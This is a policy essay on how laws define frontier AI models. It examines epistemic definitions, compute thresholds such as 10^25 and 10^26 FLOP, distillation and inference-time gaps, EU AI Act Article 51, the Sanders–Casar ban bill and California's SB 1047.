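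Similar rules for AI would cover models whose abilities and risks regulators do not yet understand, and a model would leave the class once they did. This approach fits the original worry about unexpected abilities well because it directly targets the lack of knowledge. Toner and Fist similarly recommended building the rules around uncertainty about advanced general-purpose models and using those rules to improve the government's understanding.

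"New" is harder to define for a model than for a chemical. Benzene is the same substance whoever makes it, so the agency needs to list it only once. Every training run produces a different model, and developers keep updating their models after release. A regulator would have to decide how much fine-tuning is needed before a familiar model counts as new. *Legal Considerations* acknowledges that an epistemic definition might be hard to put into practice. It would probably need either a proxy for unknown abilities or a regulator empowered to classify models by a set procedure. Such a regulator might well include the imaginary company's model because of its new training method, which a compute threshold would not account for.

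Something regulators know well can still be dangerous. The chemicals list includes hazardous substances, which need their own rules. GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that built working exploits for the Firefox browser in Epoch AI's tests, might leave an epistemic class because testers have shown what it can do. An epistemic test is therefore a good basis for a duty to evaluate and report new models, but it cannot be the only basis for controlling dangerous ones.

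### What "could" excludes

Howard comes closest to charging that "could" excludes almost nothing. He quotes the paper's explanation of the word without calling it circular, but his main argument implies that charge. He regards a foundation model as a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen, and argues that nobody can guarantee that such a device will never cause harm. For example, nobody knows how to make a computer that cannot send a blackmail threat. If regulators demand this guarantee, no developer of a general-purpose model can give it. The problem is worst for open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune for a new purpose.

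As an objection to the definition, this misses the requirement that the risk to public safety be severe. A blackmail email does not pose such a risk. The model must also add significantly to the risk, and there must be good reason to suspect that it does. A weak chatbot does not meet these conditions, even though someone could use it to write a threatening letter.

Howard's argument is more troubling for a model that regulators have already decided to cover, because it is unclear what evidence would ever end that coverage. Anderljung and colleagues write that exhaustive testing is "nearly impossible" because a foundation model might perform a vast number of tasks. They also treat the difficulty of predicting dangerous capabilities as a reason to assume that the next models might have them. If regulators can suspect a model because they don't know what it can do, and no amount of testing can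 fully tell them, they could go on suspecting it indefinitely.

The authors avoid this by asking for less than proof. Their safest category requires only that severe risk be "incredibly unlikely". When tests leave notable uncertainty, a model could still move into that category after perhaps 12 months of monitoring without clear evidence of severe risk. This is workable, though it means that a failure to find danger eventually counts as safety. A year without such evidence is a weaker sign of safety if the people most likely to discover a dangerous use are criminals who would keep it secret.

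Lawmakers could also narrow the word "could" by telling the regulator to weigh the size of the possible harm and its estimated probability. The authors suggest a scale like that of the UK's National Risk Register, in which the government rates threats to the country. A very unlikely or minor harm would then not bring a model under the rules. The authors admit the estimates would be "exceedingly difficult and contentious" to make.

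Howard would rather regulate how people use models, which would make guesses about new models unnecessary. He argues that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But he also writes that models are trivially easy to copy and that people will try to steal them. If he is right, a dangerous model creates a risk as soon as it exists, because someone could steal it and ignore the rules about use.

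### A ban on "precursor" traits

A broad "could" does more damage when it leads to a ban than when it leads to a test. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. The announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), describes a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules.

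*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that people can easily modify to do so. The clause about modification closely resembles the wording of Biden's order. The definition also includes systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

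The bill goes further than the summary, as Del Schlangen points out in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. It also bans anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and another concerns circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models can already do this kind of hacking and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen concludes that, by the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies have already developed.

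Schlangen is probably right about hacking, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has found unknown vulnerabilities and built working exploits for them. The research trait is less clear. He cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. He accepts that people could debate whether a doubling "greatly" accelerates research, but thinks the word "automate" settles the matter. A court might disagree if it read "automate the process" to mean the whole process and not just some of its steps.

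The sponsors could reply that they want to cover existing systems, since they also want to pause advanced development. But the pause ends once the regulator has set its rules, while the ban on precursor traits has no such limit in Schlangen's account. And if the bill is meant to ban systems already in use, calling it a ban on "superintelligence" is misleading.

The procedural loop is harsher under the bill than under the 2023 proposals, where a developer who wrongly thinks that the rules do not apply fails to run some tests. Under the bill, a developer may have to build and test a system to learn whether it has a forbidden trait, and by then the developer already possesses the system. According to the summary, prison terms run up to 20 years, and Schlangen notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A developer with no warning that a trait might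 emerge could perhaps argue that it was not reckless, but that defence would be hard to make for hacking, which the sponsors have publicly said today's models can do.

### Precaution in other industries

Any rule that tries to prevent harm in advance will cover some harmless things. Companies must test new drugs before selling them, including the ones that turn out to be safe. In the United States, anyone testing an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate and must operate it under restrictions. Anderljung and colleagues use both examples to support licensing. These rules exist because the products might be dangerous, but they are not circular. A company can tell that it has a new drug or an experimental aircraft, and therefore that the rule applies, before it knows whether the product is dangerous.

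The 2023 definition uses possible danger to decide who has to follow the rules, so the procedural loop is a real defect in its wording. A legislature can fix it with a compute screen, a reference model or a list of models that regulators already understand, though each will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Precautionary rules commonly use language as broad as "could". That breadth is acceptable when developers have to test and report and can leave the class after a good result, but much harder to defend when it leads directly to a ban. The complaint that the definition assumes its conclusion applies only to people who switch between the two meanings of "frontier", not to the 2023 paper.

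## Using training compute in place of danger

A law can avoid the procedural loop by using a criterion that developers can check without first testing a model for danger. Lawmakers have mostly chosen the amount of computation used in training. Michelle Lopes Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, reports that California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's threshold is 10^25. Whether these laws cover the right models depends on how well the number of operations predicts danger.

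### Why lawmakers chose compute

The main reason for using training compute in place of danger is that more compute has generally produced more capable models. Researchers have found scaling laws that relate training compute to a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls fairly smoothly as compute rises, provided the developer increases model size and the amount of data in the right proportion. Models with lower loss also tend to do better at practical tasks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds by arguing that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute.

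Compute is also convenient to measure. Developers have to plan how much they will use before training starts, and Heim and Koessler point out that a cloud provider can later confirm how much its customer used without seeing the model's design or data. Benchmark scores, by contrast, aren't available until there is a model to test, and a developer could lower its score on a benchmark without making the model much less capable.

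The last advantage is that compute tracks a developer's ability to pay. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26 FLOP. These estimates assume an optimistic price for chip rental and exclude staff and experiments. A company that can spend that much on one run can probably afford to evaluate the result. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compared the two thresholds in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024). He thought that very few US companies had spent $100 million on a single run but that many companies had spent more than $10 million, probably including Mistral in France. He predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than its drafters expected.

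### Where 10^26 came from

These advantages do not determine which number a lawmaker should choose. When Biden's order set the US threshold in October 2023, the largest known models had used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP or less. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 5.0 × 10^25 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced that December. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, groups the order with proposals to set the threshold above every model already in use. According to KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, the people who drafted such rules called them an imperfect starting point for distinguishing the best existing systems from the next generation.

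The number is therefore a relative definition fixed in 2023, plus a margin of two to five times. The best-known critic of these thresholds is Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI developer Cohere. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) complains that no policy includes a reason for using 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP rather than another number. She is right that there was no evidence of a jump in danger at either point.

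### Estimating a model's compute

The standard estimate for a language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has about 400 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 3.6 times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the US one.

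Many newer models are sparse, meaning they consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The formula therefore uses only the "active" parameters. Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the formula, its training took 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13), or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than a third of the EU threshold and 3% of the US one. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023, since updated) reports that the Kimi design has a trillion parameters in total, 32 billion of them active.

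Hooker points out that existing policies do not specify how to count the experts. If a regulator used all trillion parameters, the estimate for Kimi K2 would rise about thirtyfold to 9.3 × 10^25, close to the US threshold. She recommends including the FLOP for every expert because the model's performance depends on all of them. But a count of the operations actually performed already includes each expert's work on the tokens it processed, so using all trillion parameters would add operations that never took place.

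| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | EU line (10^25) | US line (10^26) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 3.0 × 10^24 | Formula | Below | Below |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 9.4 × 10^24 | Formula, pre-training only | Just below | Below |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI | Above | Below |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Epoch AI | Above | Below |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI | Above | Above |

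Kimi K2 is more capable than Llama 3.1 405B, although its training used roughly a twelfth of the compute. It scores 140.4 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, level with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small closed model that Anthropic released three months later. A year of progress in training methods explains some of its lead over Llama. But a European regulator going by compute alone would look only at Llama, the weaker model.

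Published figures for the leading closed models of 2026 are hard to find. The largest training run known to Epoch AI in 2026 was still xAI's Grok 4, from 2025. When a developer does not disclose enough to calculate compute directly, Epoch may infer it from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25 and the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so the method wrongly put the model above the EU threshold. A regulator can demand the real numbers, but journalists and competitors who suspect a company has crossed a threshold usually cannot check.

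### From compute to risk

Heim and Koessler write that compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. They call compute a "very crude proxy" because each of these correlations is imperfect.

The correlation between compute and risk weakens with each link in the chain. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8 and that compute affected risk only through them. In a simple linear model the correlations multiply, so the overall correlation would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Compute would then account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk between models.

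Training compute predicts a model's loss better than it predicts its capabilities, at least among models built with similar methods. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and performance then rose sharply at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. On a few tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones.

The link from capabilities to risk is the weakest, since risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Hooker adds that, under a compute threshold, two models trained with the same compute count as equally risky even if only one has had safety training. This objection is stronger for closed models than for open-weight ones, whose users can often remove the safety training.

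### Capable models below the line

Even if everyone measured compute perfectly, a developer could build a very capable model without crossing a threshold, for example by using better data. Hooker cites a large body of research in which removing duplicates and low-quality text reduced the training needed to reach the same performance. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) states that A.X K2, a large sparse model from South Korea, was trained on about 8.5 trillion tokens, compared with about 10 trillion for its predecessor, and scored more than 30 percentage points higher on some benchmarks. Its developers credit better data processing, although other differences between the two models may have helped. By the formula, A.X K2 used about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of the EU threshold, yet its developers found it competitive with leading open-weight models.

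Developers can also stay below a compute threshold through distillation, which means training a small "student" model on text produced by a large "teacher". Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law firm's analysis, describes a student nearly as capable as its teacher that stays below 10^25 FLOP because it is smaller. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model from the first example writes 5 trillion tokens for a student with 30 billion parameters. Training the student takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Producing the text takes about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, because generating text requires only two operations per parameter per token. The EU says that computation used to produce such synthetic data counts, but the total is still less than half its threshold. The student would exceed the threshold only if the regulator also counted the teacher's own training. New York's law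 originally covered distilled models, but Maldonado reports that amendments in March 2026 removed that coverage.

A developer can also spend computation when a model answers rather than during training. The model might reason at length before replying, or attempt a problem a thousand times and keep the best result. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) offers a rule of thumb that ten times more computation per answer is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute. By this rule, using 10,000 times the normal computation on a question, which is four tenfold increases, is worth 2.8 tenfold increases in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would then perform like one trained with nearly 10^27 FLOP, though neither the EU nor the US threshold would have covered it.

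Ord admits that many techniques stop helping well before that point. The gains are also largest on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Whoever runs the model has to pay for the extra computation every time, which makes a stolen or freely downloaded model less useful to a criminal with little money. But a few very expensive answers may be enough to find one serious software vulnerability.

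A threshold could also count the computation a model spends on answers, but Ord sees a serious problem with this. Training compute is a property of the model, while computation spent on answers depends on how each user uses it. The threshold would then have to identify dangerous uses rather than dangerous models. He suggests, without much enthusiasm, a lower training threshold for models trained to benefit from long reasoning.

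Compute thresholds also give developers an incentive to stay just under them. Hooker invokes Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, a developer could have avoided the lower threshold for biological models in Biden's order by keeping biological sequences below half of its training data. Heim and Koessler reply that general compute thresholds are hard to game because, with the same methods, a model trained on less compute is less capable and so less risky. That is convincing when the cut in compute is large, but a company planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP could drop just below the US threshold and lose very little capability. The resulting model would be about as dangerous as the one originally planned, though any sharp cutoff has this problem.

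### A first filter

Hooker concludes that the thresholds in existing policies are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She would use several measures of a model together, and she wants governments to state which risks concern them and how to count FLOP. She shows that small models often beat much larger ones, such as Meta's Llama-3 8B against Falcon 180B. This part of her evidence is weaker than it looks, because she measures size in parameters, and a model with fewer parameters can use more training compute. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, while training one with 176 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^23.

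Heim and Koessler think her essay lacks nuance about what thresholds are for. They want compute used only as a first filter, with later tests used to choose the safeguards, and they would let a developer drop early precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. They also want most AI rules to ignore compute. They think copyright rules, for instance, should apply to every general-purpose model, and rules against discrimination should mainly address the uses where it occurs, such as hiring.

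A filter like this does not have to rank models correctly, so some of the later evidence against compute has little bearing on it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, but that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. This undercuts the claim that the most compute makes the best model, but it is only a minor problem for a filter as long as all three models are above the threshold.

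Missing a dangerous model is a bigger problem, because nobody has to test models below the threshold. A first filter should therefore have a low threshold and light requirements. Heim and Koessler themselves write that, other things being equal, stricter requirements call for higher thresholds. Biden's order and the EU's Act did the opposite. The order mostly required companies to report information, at the higher threshold of 10^26, while the Act requires them to evaluate models and reduce risks at 10^25. Heim and Koessler still found both largely consistent with their advice, because neither used compute alone to decide which safeguards a model ultimately needs.

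Their advice to count only pre-training, the long initial run on broad data, has held up less well. They excluded later fine-tuning because it usually added about 1% to the total, but developers have since put much more effort into teaching models to reason after pre-training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warns that thresholds based on pre-training may miss new sources of capability. The EU's broader count, which includes fine-tuning and synthetic data, now looks like the better choice, although it is harder to apply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists distillation and the computation models use when answering as gaps in current thresholds.

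Whether a model exceeds the EU threshold can depend on which training counts. DeepSeek describes its V4-Pro model as having 49 billion active parameters and more than 32 trillion pre-training tokens. At exactly 32 trillion tokens, the formula gives 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so another 6% would put the model over the threshold. DeepSeek also trained separate expert versions in particular fields and distilled them into a single model. The model is probably below the threshold if only pre-training counts, but it may be above if the expert training and distillation also count, as the EU's wording suggests.

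### Article 51 of the EU AI Act

The EU does not rely on compute alone. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. There are two ways for a model to enter the class:

- Technical evaluations, including benchmarks, show that it has these capabilities. The law presumes that it does if training took more than 10^25 FLOP.
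- The European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Commission has to consider criteria in an annex, such as the number of parameters, the quality of the data, test results and the number of users.

Crossing the compute threshold therefore puts a model in the regulated category, at least provisionally, but models below it can be included too. The Commission could designate Kimi K2 or a distilled model if it found their capabilities comparable to those of the leading models. A developer whose model is above the threshold can rebut the presumption, which Maldonado describes as showing that the model's capabilities are inferior to those of the most advanced models.

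Rebuttal, like the self-exemption that Toner and Fist describe, fixes the procedural loop for models above the compute threshold, because a developer that runs no tests stays covered. Harmless models can also be exempted, unless they are among the best.

The option to rebut the presumption restores the comparison with other models, but not the danger test of the 2023 definition. A developer whose model trails the leaders could rebut the presumption even if the model is good at hacking, while the developer of a harmless leading model could not. If GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that was six to seven months behind on hacking, had used more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, its developer could argue that it is inferior. The Commission would then have to decide how far behind a model must be to rebut the presumption.

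Below the threshold, someone still has to notice a model before it can be designated. Caputo doubts that the EU's AI Office has the resources to evaluate every general-purpose model. He expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives officials a definite cutoff. Designation can catch individual models that the threshold misses, especially well-known ones like DeepSeek's, but it is less likely to catch a capable model from a company that nobody is watching.

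### Rules on uses instead

A more radical answer is to regulate what people do with AI rather than rely on technical proxies. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, argue that general-purpose models make poor regulatory targets. The same model can screen job applicants, write children's stories and draft legal documents, and each use raises different concerns. These uses share only technical features, such as size and compute, which are poor indicators of any particular harm, so rules based on them are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

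Critics warn that companies will switch techniques to avoid a technical definition. They cite the EU's law on genetically modified crops, which targeted recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers turned to using chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, which may be at least as risky. A law about the safety of the resulting crops would have covered both methods. Similarly, a law against using AI to commit fraud applies to a model of any size.

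Regulating the use of AI works well when the user is someone the law can deter or punish, such as an employer or a bank, but much less well against a terrorist who wants to make a pathogen. Making biological weapons is already a crime, so another law against doing it with AI would add little, and a penalty cannot undo an epidemic. If the dangerous model is open-weight, the authorities cannot recall it. The developer may therefore be the last person a regulator can reach while the harm is still preventable.

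Wang, Barocas and colleagues largely accept this. They would allow technical proxies when rules on uses are demonstrably impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harms. They compare catastrophic AI risks to nuclear safety, where governments control materials and facilities in advance. Their argument is therefore a good reason not to apply a compute threshold to hiring or copyright, but it allows one in a law about biological weapons. The legislature would have to show that this class of models poses a plausible danger, which is easier than it would be for each developer to show the same of a model that does not exist yet.

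Open-weight models meet their first condition most easily, because an open release is permanent. Current compute thresholds fit this reasoning poorly. The open-weight Kimi K2 is below both thresholds, and the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro is too if only pre-training compute counts, while the closed Grok 4 is above both.

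## A moving frontier and a fixed line

The laws of California, New York and Illinois set a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but the models it applies to keep changing. Developers buy more computing power every year, so more models exceed the threshold. They also learn to get the same ability from less computation, so later models can fall below the threshold with abilities that once took 10^26 FLOP. A regulator that never adjusts the number could have more models than it can examine and still miss some of the dangerous ones.

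### Models above the line

The first known model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, more than a year after Biden's order introduced the threshold, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch expected about 10 notable models above the threshold by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030.

To get these figures, Epoch first projected the largest training run of each year from hardware spending, the price of computing power and training time. It then assumed that other models would trail the largest one in roughly the same pattern as between 2010 and 2024, and counted how many would exceed the threshold. The total for 2030 is 61 if investment levels off and only one or two developers sustain it, and 528 if AI proves very profitable and many companies join in. Epoch counts all the versions a developer builds from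 one training run as a single model, so a regulator who had to look at every version would have more to review than these totals.

It is hard to tell whether the projection is on track. An August 2026 table from Epoch AI has estimates above 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4, but none for most of the year's leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) writes that "only a handful" of models are believed to have passed 10^26. Published estimates also change a lot. Epoch AI put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, below the US line, but at 3.8 × 10^26 in the newer table, well above it.

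Growth may also have been slower than Epoch expected, because OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer says this was because chips were scarce and extra training in reasoning offered comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost. Epoch thought OpenAI would probably return to larger runs with GPT-6.

The number of models above the EU's lower threshold has grown faster. By mid-2025 Epoch had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the same year, projects between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

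Epoch concludes that a regulator with a fixed threshold will have to either expand its capacity or update the threshold. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that a threshold set at today's frontier will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. How soon that happens depends on the price of computing. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* puts the cost of a 10^26 run in 2024 at more than $100 million, and Epoch's median projection is that computing power per dollar will rise about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, a run that cost $100 million in 2024 would cost about $45 million in 2027 and $21 million in 2030. Few small firms will spend that much on one model. Ball's concern applies more to the EU, where a run at the threshold costs a tenth as much.

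Whether a class with many models is too broad also depends on the law's purpose. Epoch expects 10^26 FLOP to be an average amount of training compute for a notable model by 2030, so a law that uses this threshold to identify the most advanced models would by then cover far too many. But better training methods should make a 10^26 model of 2030 much more capable than one from 2025. If the law is meant for dangerous models, all 235 might belong in the class unless society's defences had improved. If they did belong, the legislature should hire more inspectors rather than raise the threshold.

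### Capable models below the line

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute buys. If it improves by a factor of r each year, then after t years a developer can reach the same capability with:

compute needed = original compute ÷ r^t

The usual value for r is about 3, based on a 2024 study in which Epoch AI analysed 231 language models. Epoch found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement per year. If we round this to threefold, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^26 ÷ 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, after three years. This is about 3.7% of the US threshold and 37% of the EU's.

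The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still relies on a 2024 study for its estimate of algorithmic progress, which ranges from twofold to sixfold a year. Newer estimates are higher and less certain. A February 2026 essay in Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold a year when later stages of training are included, with an 80% credible interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures only how quickly later developers reach a capability that already exists. That speed is arguably what matters for a threshold, because a threshold stops working when somebody can use little compute to reproduce an ability that used to require a lot.

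| Improvement per year | Basis | Compute needed after three years, starting from 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twofold | Low end of the 2026 interval | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Threefold | Epoch AI's 2024 estimate, rounded | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Tenfold | Best guess from 2026 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| Fiftyfold | High end of the 2026 interval | 8.0 × 10^20 |

The last row is hard to believe because it would mean that one chip could now match a model that would have been very expensive to train in 2023. A single Nvidia A100 at full speed could complete 8 × 10^20 FLOP in about a month. The highest rates may hold for short periods or particular abilities, but they probably don't compound for three years. Even at the lowest rate in the table, though, the compute needed falls to an eighth.

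The estimates differ so much because researchers have little data. Many developers don't publish their training compute, and models soon reach the top scores on benchmarks, so it's hard to compare models released years apart. According to the newsletter essay, developers can also tune models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

A single yearly rate may also be the wrong way to describe the improvement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares small models built with older and newer methods and finds that the newer methods help more as training compute grows. In one comparison, a modern transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Developers with little compute would therefore gain less from new methods than the average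 rate implies. However, the largest of these experiments used only about 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from them to training runs a hundred thousand times larger.

Comparisons of individual models also show the problem. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model known to cross the US line. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had released R1, which anyone could download, a month earlier. The two models score about the same on Epoch's index of general capability (139.7 for R1 and 139.1 for Grok 3), but Epoch estimates that R1 took 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, 1% of the 3.5 × 10^26 it estimates for Grok 3. R1's score came partly from training in reasoning, and Ball notes that thresholds designed before such training existed would have missed many reasoning models. In 2026 DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored slightly higher than Grok 4 with about a fiftieth of the compute.

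The index measures general ability, so these scores don't prove that R1 or V4-Pro is as dangerous as the larger models. But a legislature that uses compute as a proxy assumes that danger rises with general ability. If that is right, the smaller models belong in the class too.

### SB 1047's two answers

California legislators tried to account for the passage of time in SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. *Legal Considerations* compares two versions of the bill's definition of a "covered model".

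The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model that met either of these conditions:

- Its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations.
- Its developer used enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform at least as well, on common benchmarks, as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024.

The second condition fixed the required performance at the 2024 level but allowed the amount of compute to fall. If a developer in 2027 could expect to reach that level with 3.7 × 10^24 operations, the law would have covered its model.

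Critics said the bill would stifle innovation, and the State Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final version dropped the performance test. Until 2027, it would have covered a newly trained model only if training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, at the average market price of cloud computing when training began. It would also have covered anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds, but only the legislature could have changed the cost thresholds, because they were part of the statute.

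Both versions add a second test because the ability and the price of a model trained with 10^26 operations will change in a few years. The Senate's text accounts for better methods, which let a smaller training run produce the same ability. It joins the second test with "or", so the test can only bring more models in. The final text accounts for cheaper hardware, which lets smaller companies afford a large training run, and uses "and", so its second test can only take models out.

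A rough calculation shows how far apart the two would have moved. Suppose efficiency improves threefold a year, computing power per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year, and 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million in 2024. Suppose also that the state agency leaves its number alone. The smallest training run that each text covers is then:

| Year | May 2024 text | Final text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
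| 2027 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 2030 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 4.8 × 10^26 |

The two lines differ by a factor of about 60 by 2027 and 3,500 by 2030. The final text might have exempted some models from the first day, since Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate of the cost of a 10^26 run was $70 million.

The cost floor makes sense as protection for developers who can't afford to comply. But it is a poor way to find dangerous models, because it excludes models that cost little to train. A dangerous model is worse if it is cheap to train, because more people can build it.

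The Senate's test had the right aim but would have been difficult to apply. It compared models with one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, and Epoch knows of no such model released that year. The nearest is Grok 3, released in February 2025. Since R1 matched Grok 3 on Epoch's index, a regulator could have argued almost immediately that the law covered R1, which was trained with 3.5 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek could have replied that the test depends on what one could reasonably expect from a quantity of compute, and that few people in 2024 expected such performance from so little compute. A court would have had to decide what experts at the time should have known.

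### Thresholds that move

The simplest way to keep up with better methods is to write the decline into the law, for example by dividing the threshold by three every January. The rule would stay precise, and a company planning a model could look up the threshold for any future year. But the legislature has to guess the rate, and the error compounds. If the compute needed for a given capability actually falls tenfold a year, then after three years the threshold stands at 3.7 × 10^24 while developers need only 10^23. If it falls only twofold a year, the threshold is more than three times too low by then.

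Efficiency also improves unevenly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the gains it measured (on a logarithmic scale) to a single change, the switch from LSTMs to transformers. A falling threshold would also cover many old and weak models unless the law applied each year's threshold only to models trained that year. By May 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP.

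A law could instead set a threshold that rises with the frontier, for instance by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. With Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25. This would keep the number of covered models manageable. Epoch's median projection for 2030 is 11 notable models within a factor of ten of the largest run (3 to 56 in its other scenarios), compared with 235 above a fixed threshold of 10^26.

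Like other relative definitions, though, such a line stops covering models that are still dangerous. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a model trained with the most compute falls below a tenth of the leader's compute in about 17 months. Meanwhile, better methods reduce the compute that others need to match its abilities. If the line rises fivefold a year and the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold, the ratio between them grows fifteenfold a year. Measuring capability instead of compute helps only a little if the standard still depends on the leading models. A line set six months behind them would already exclude GLM-5.3, even though the model has produced working exploits for Firefox.

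Ball gives a good reason to watch the leading developers anyway. Their most advanced models show governments what a much wider range of people, including criminals, will soon be able to do. This justifies making them test their models and report the results. Once smaller models have the same abilities, however, governments know about the danger but have no rules for the developers who now create it.

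Scheduled review lets officials look at the evidence each year and lower the line after a breakthrough in training methods, or raise it if defences have improved. The line is still fixed between reviews, so with a threefold improvement each year it can be three times out of date by the next one. Officials can also still disagree about what the line is for, and cite the same pace of progress to raise it because 200 models are regulated or to lower it because a capable model sits just below it.

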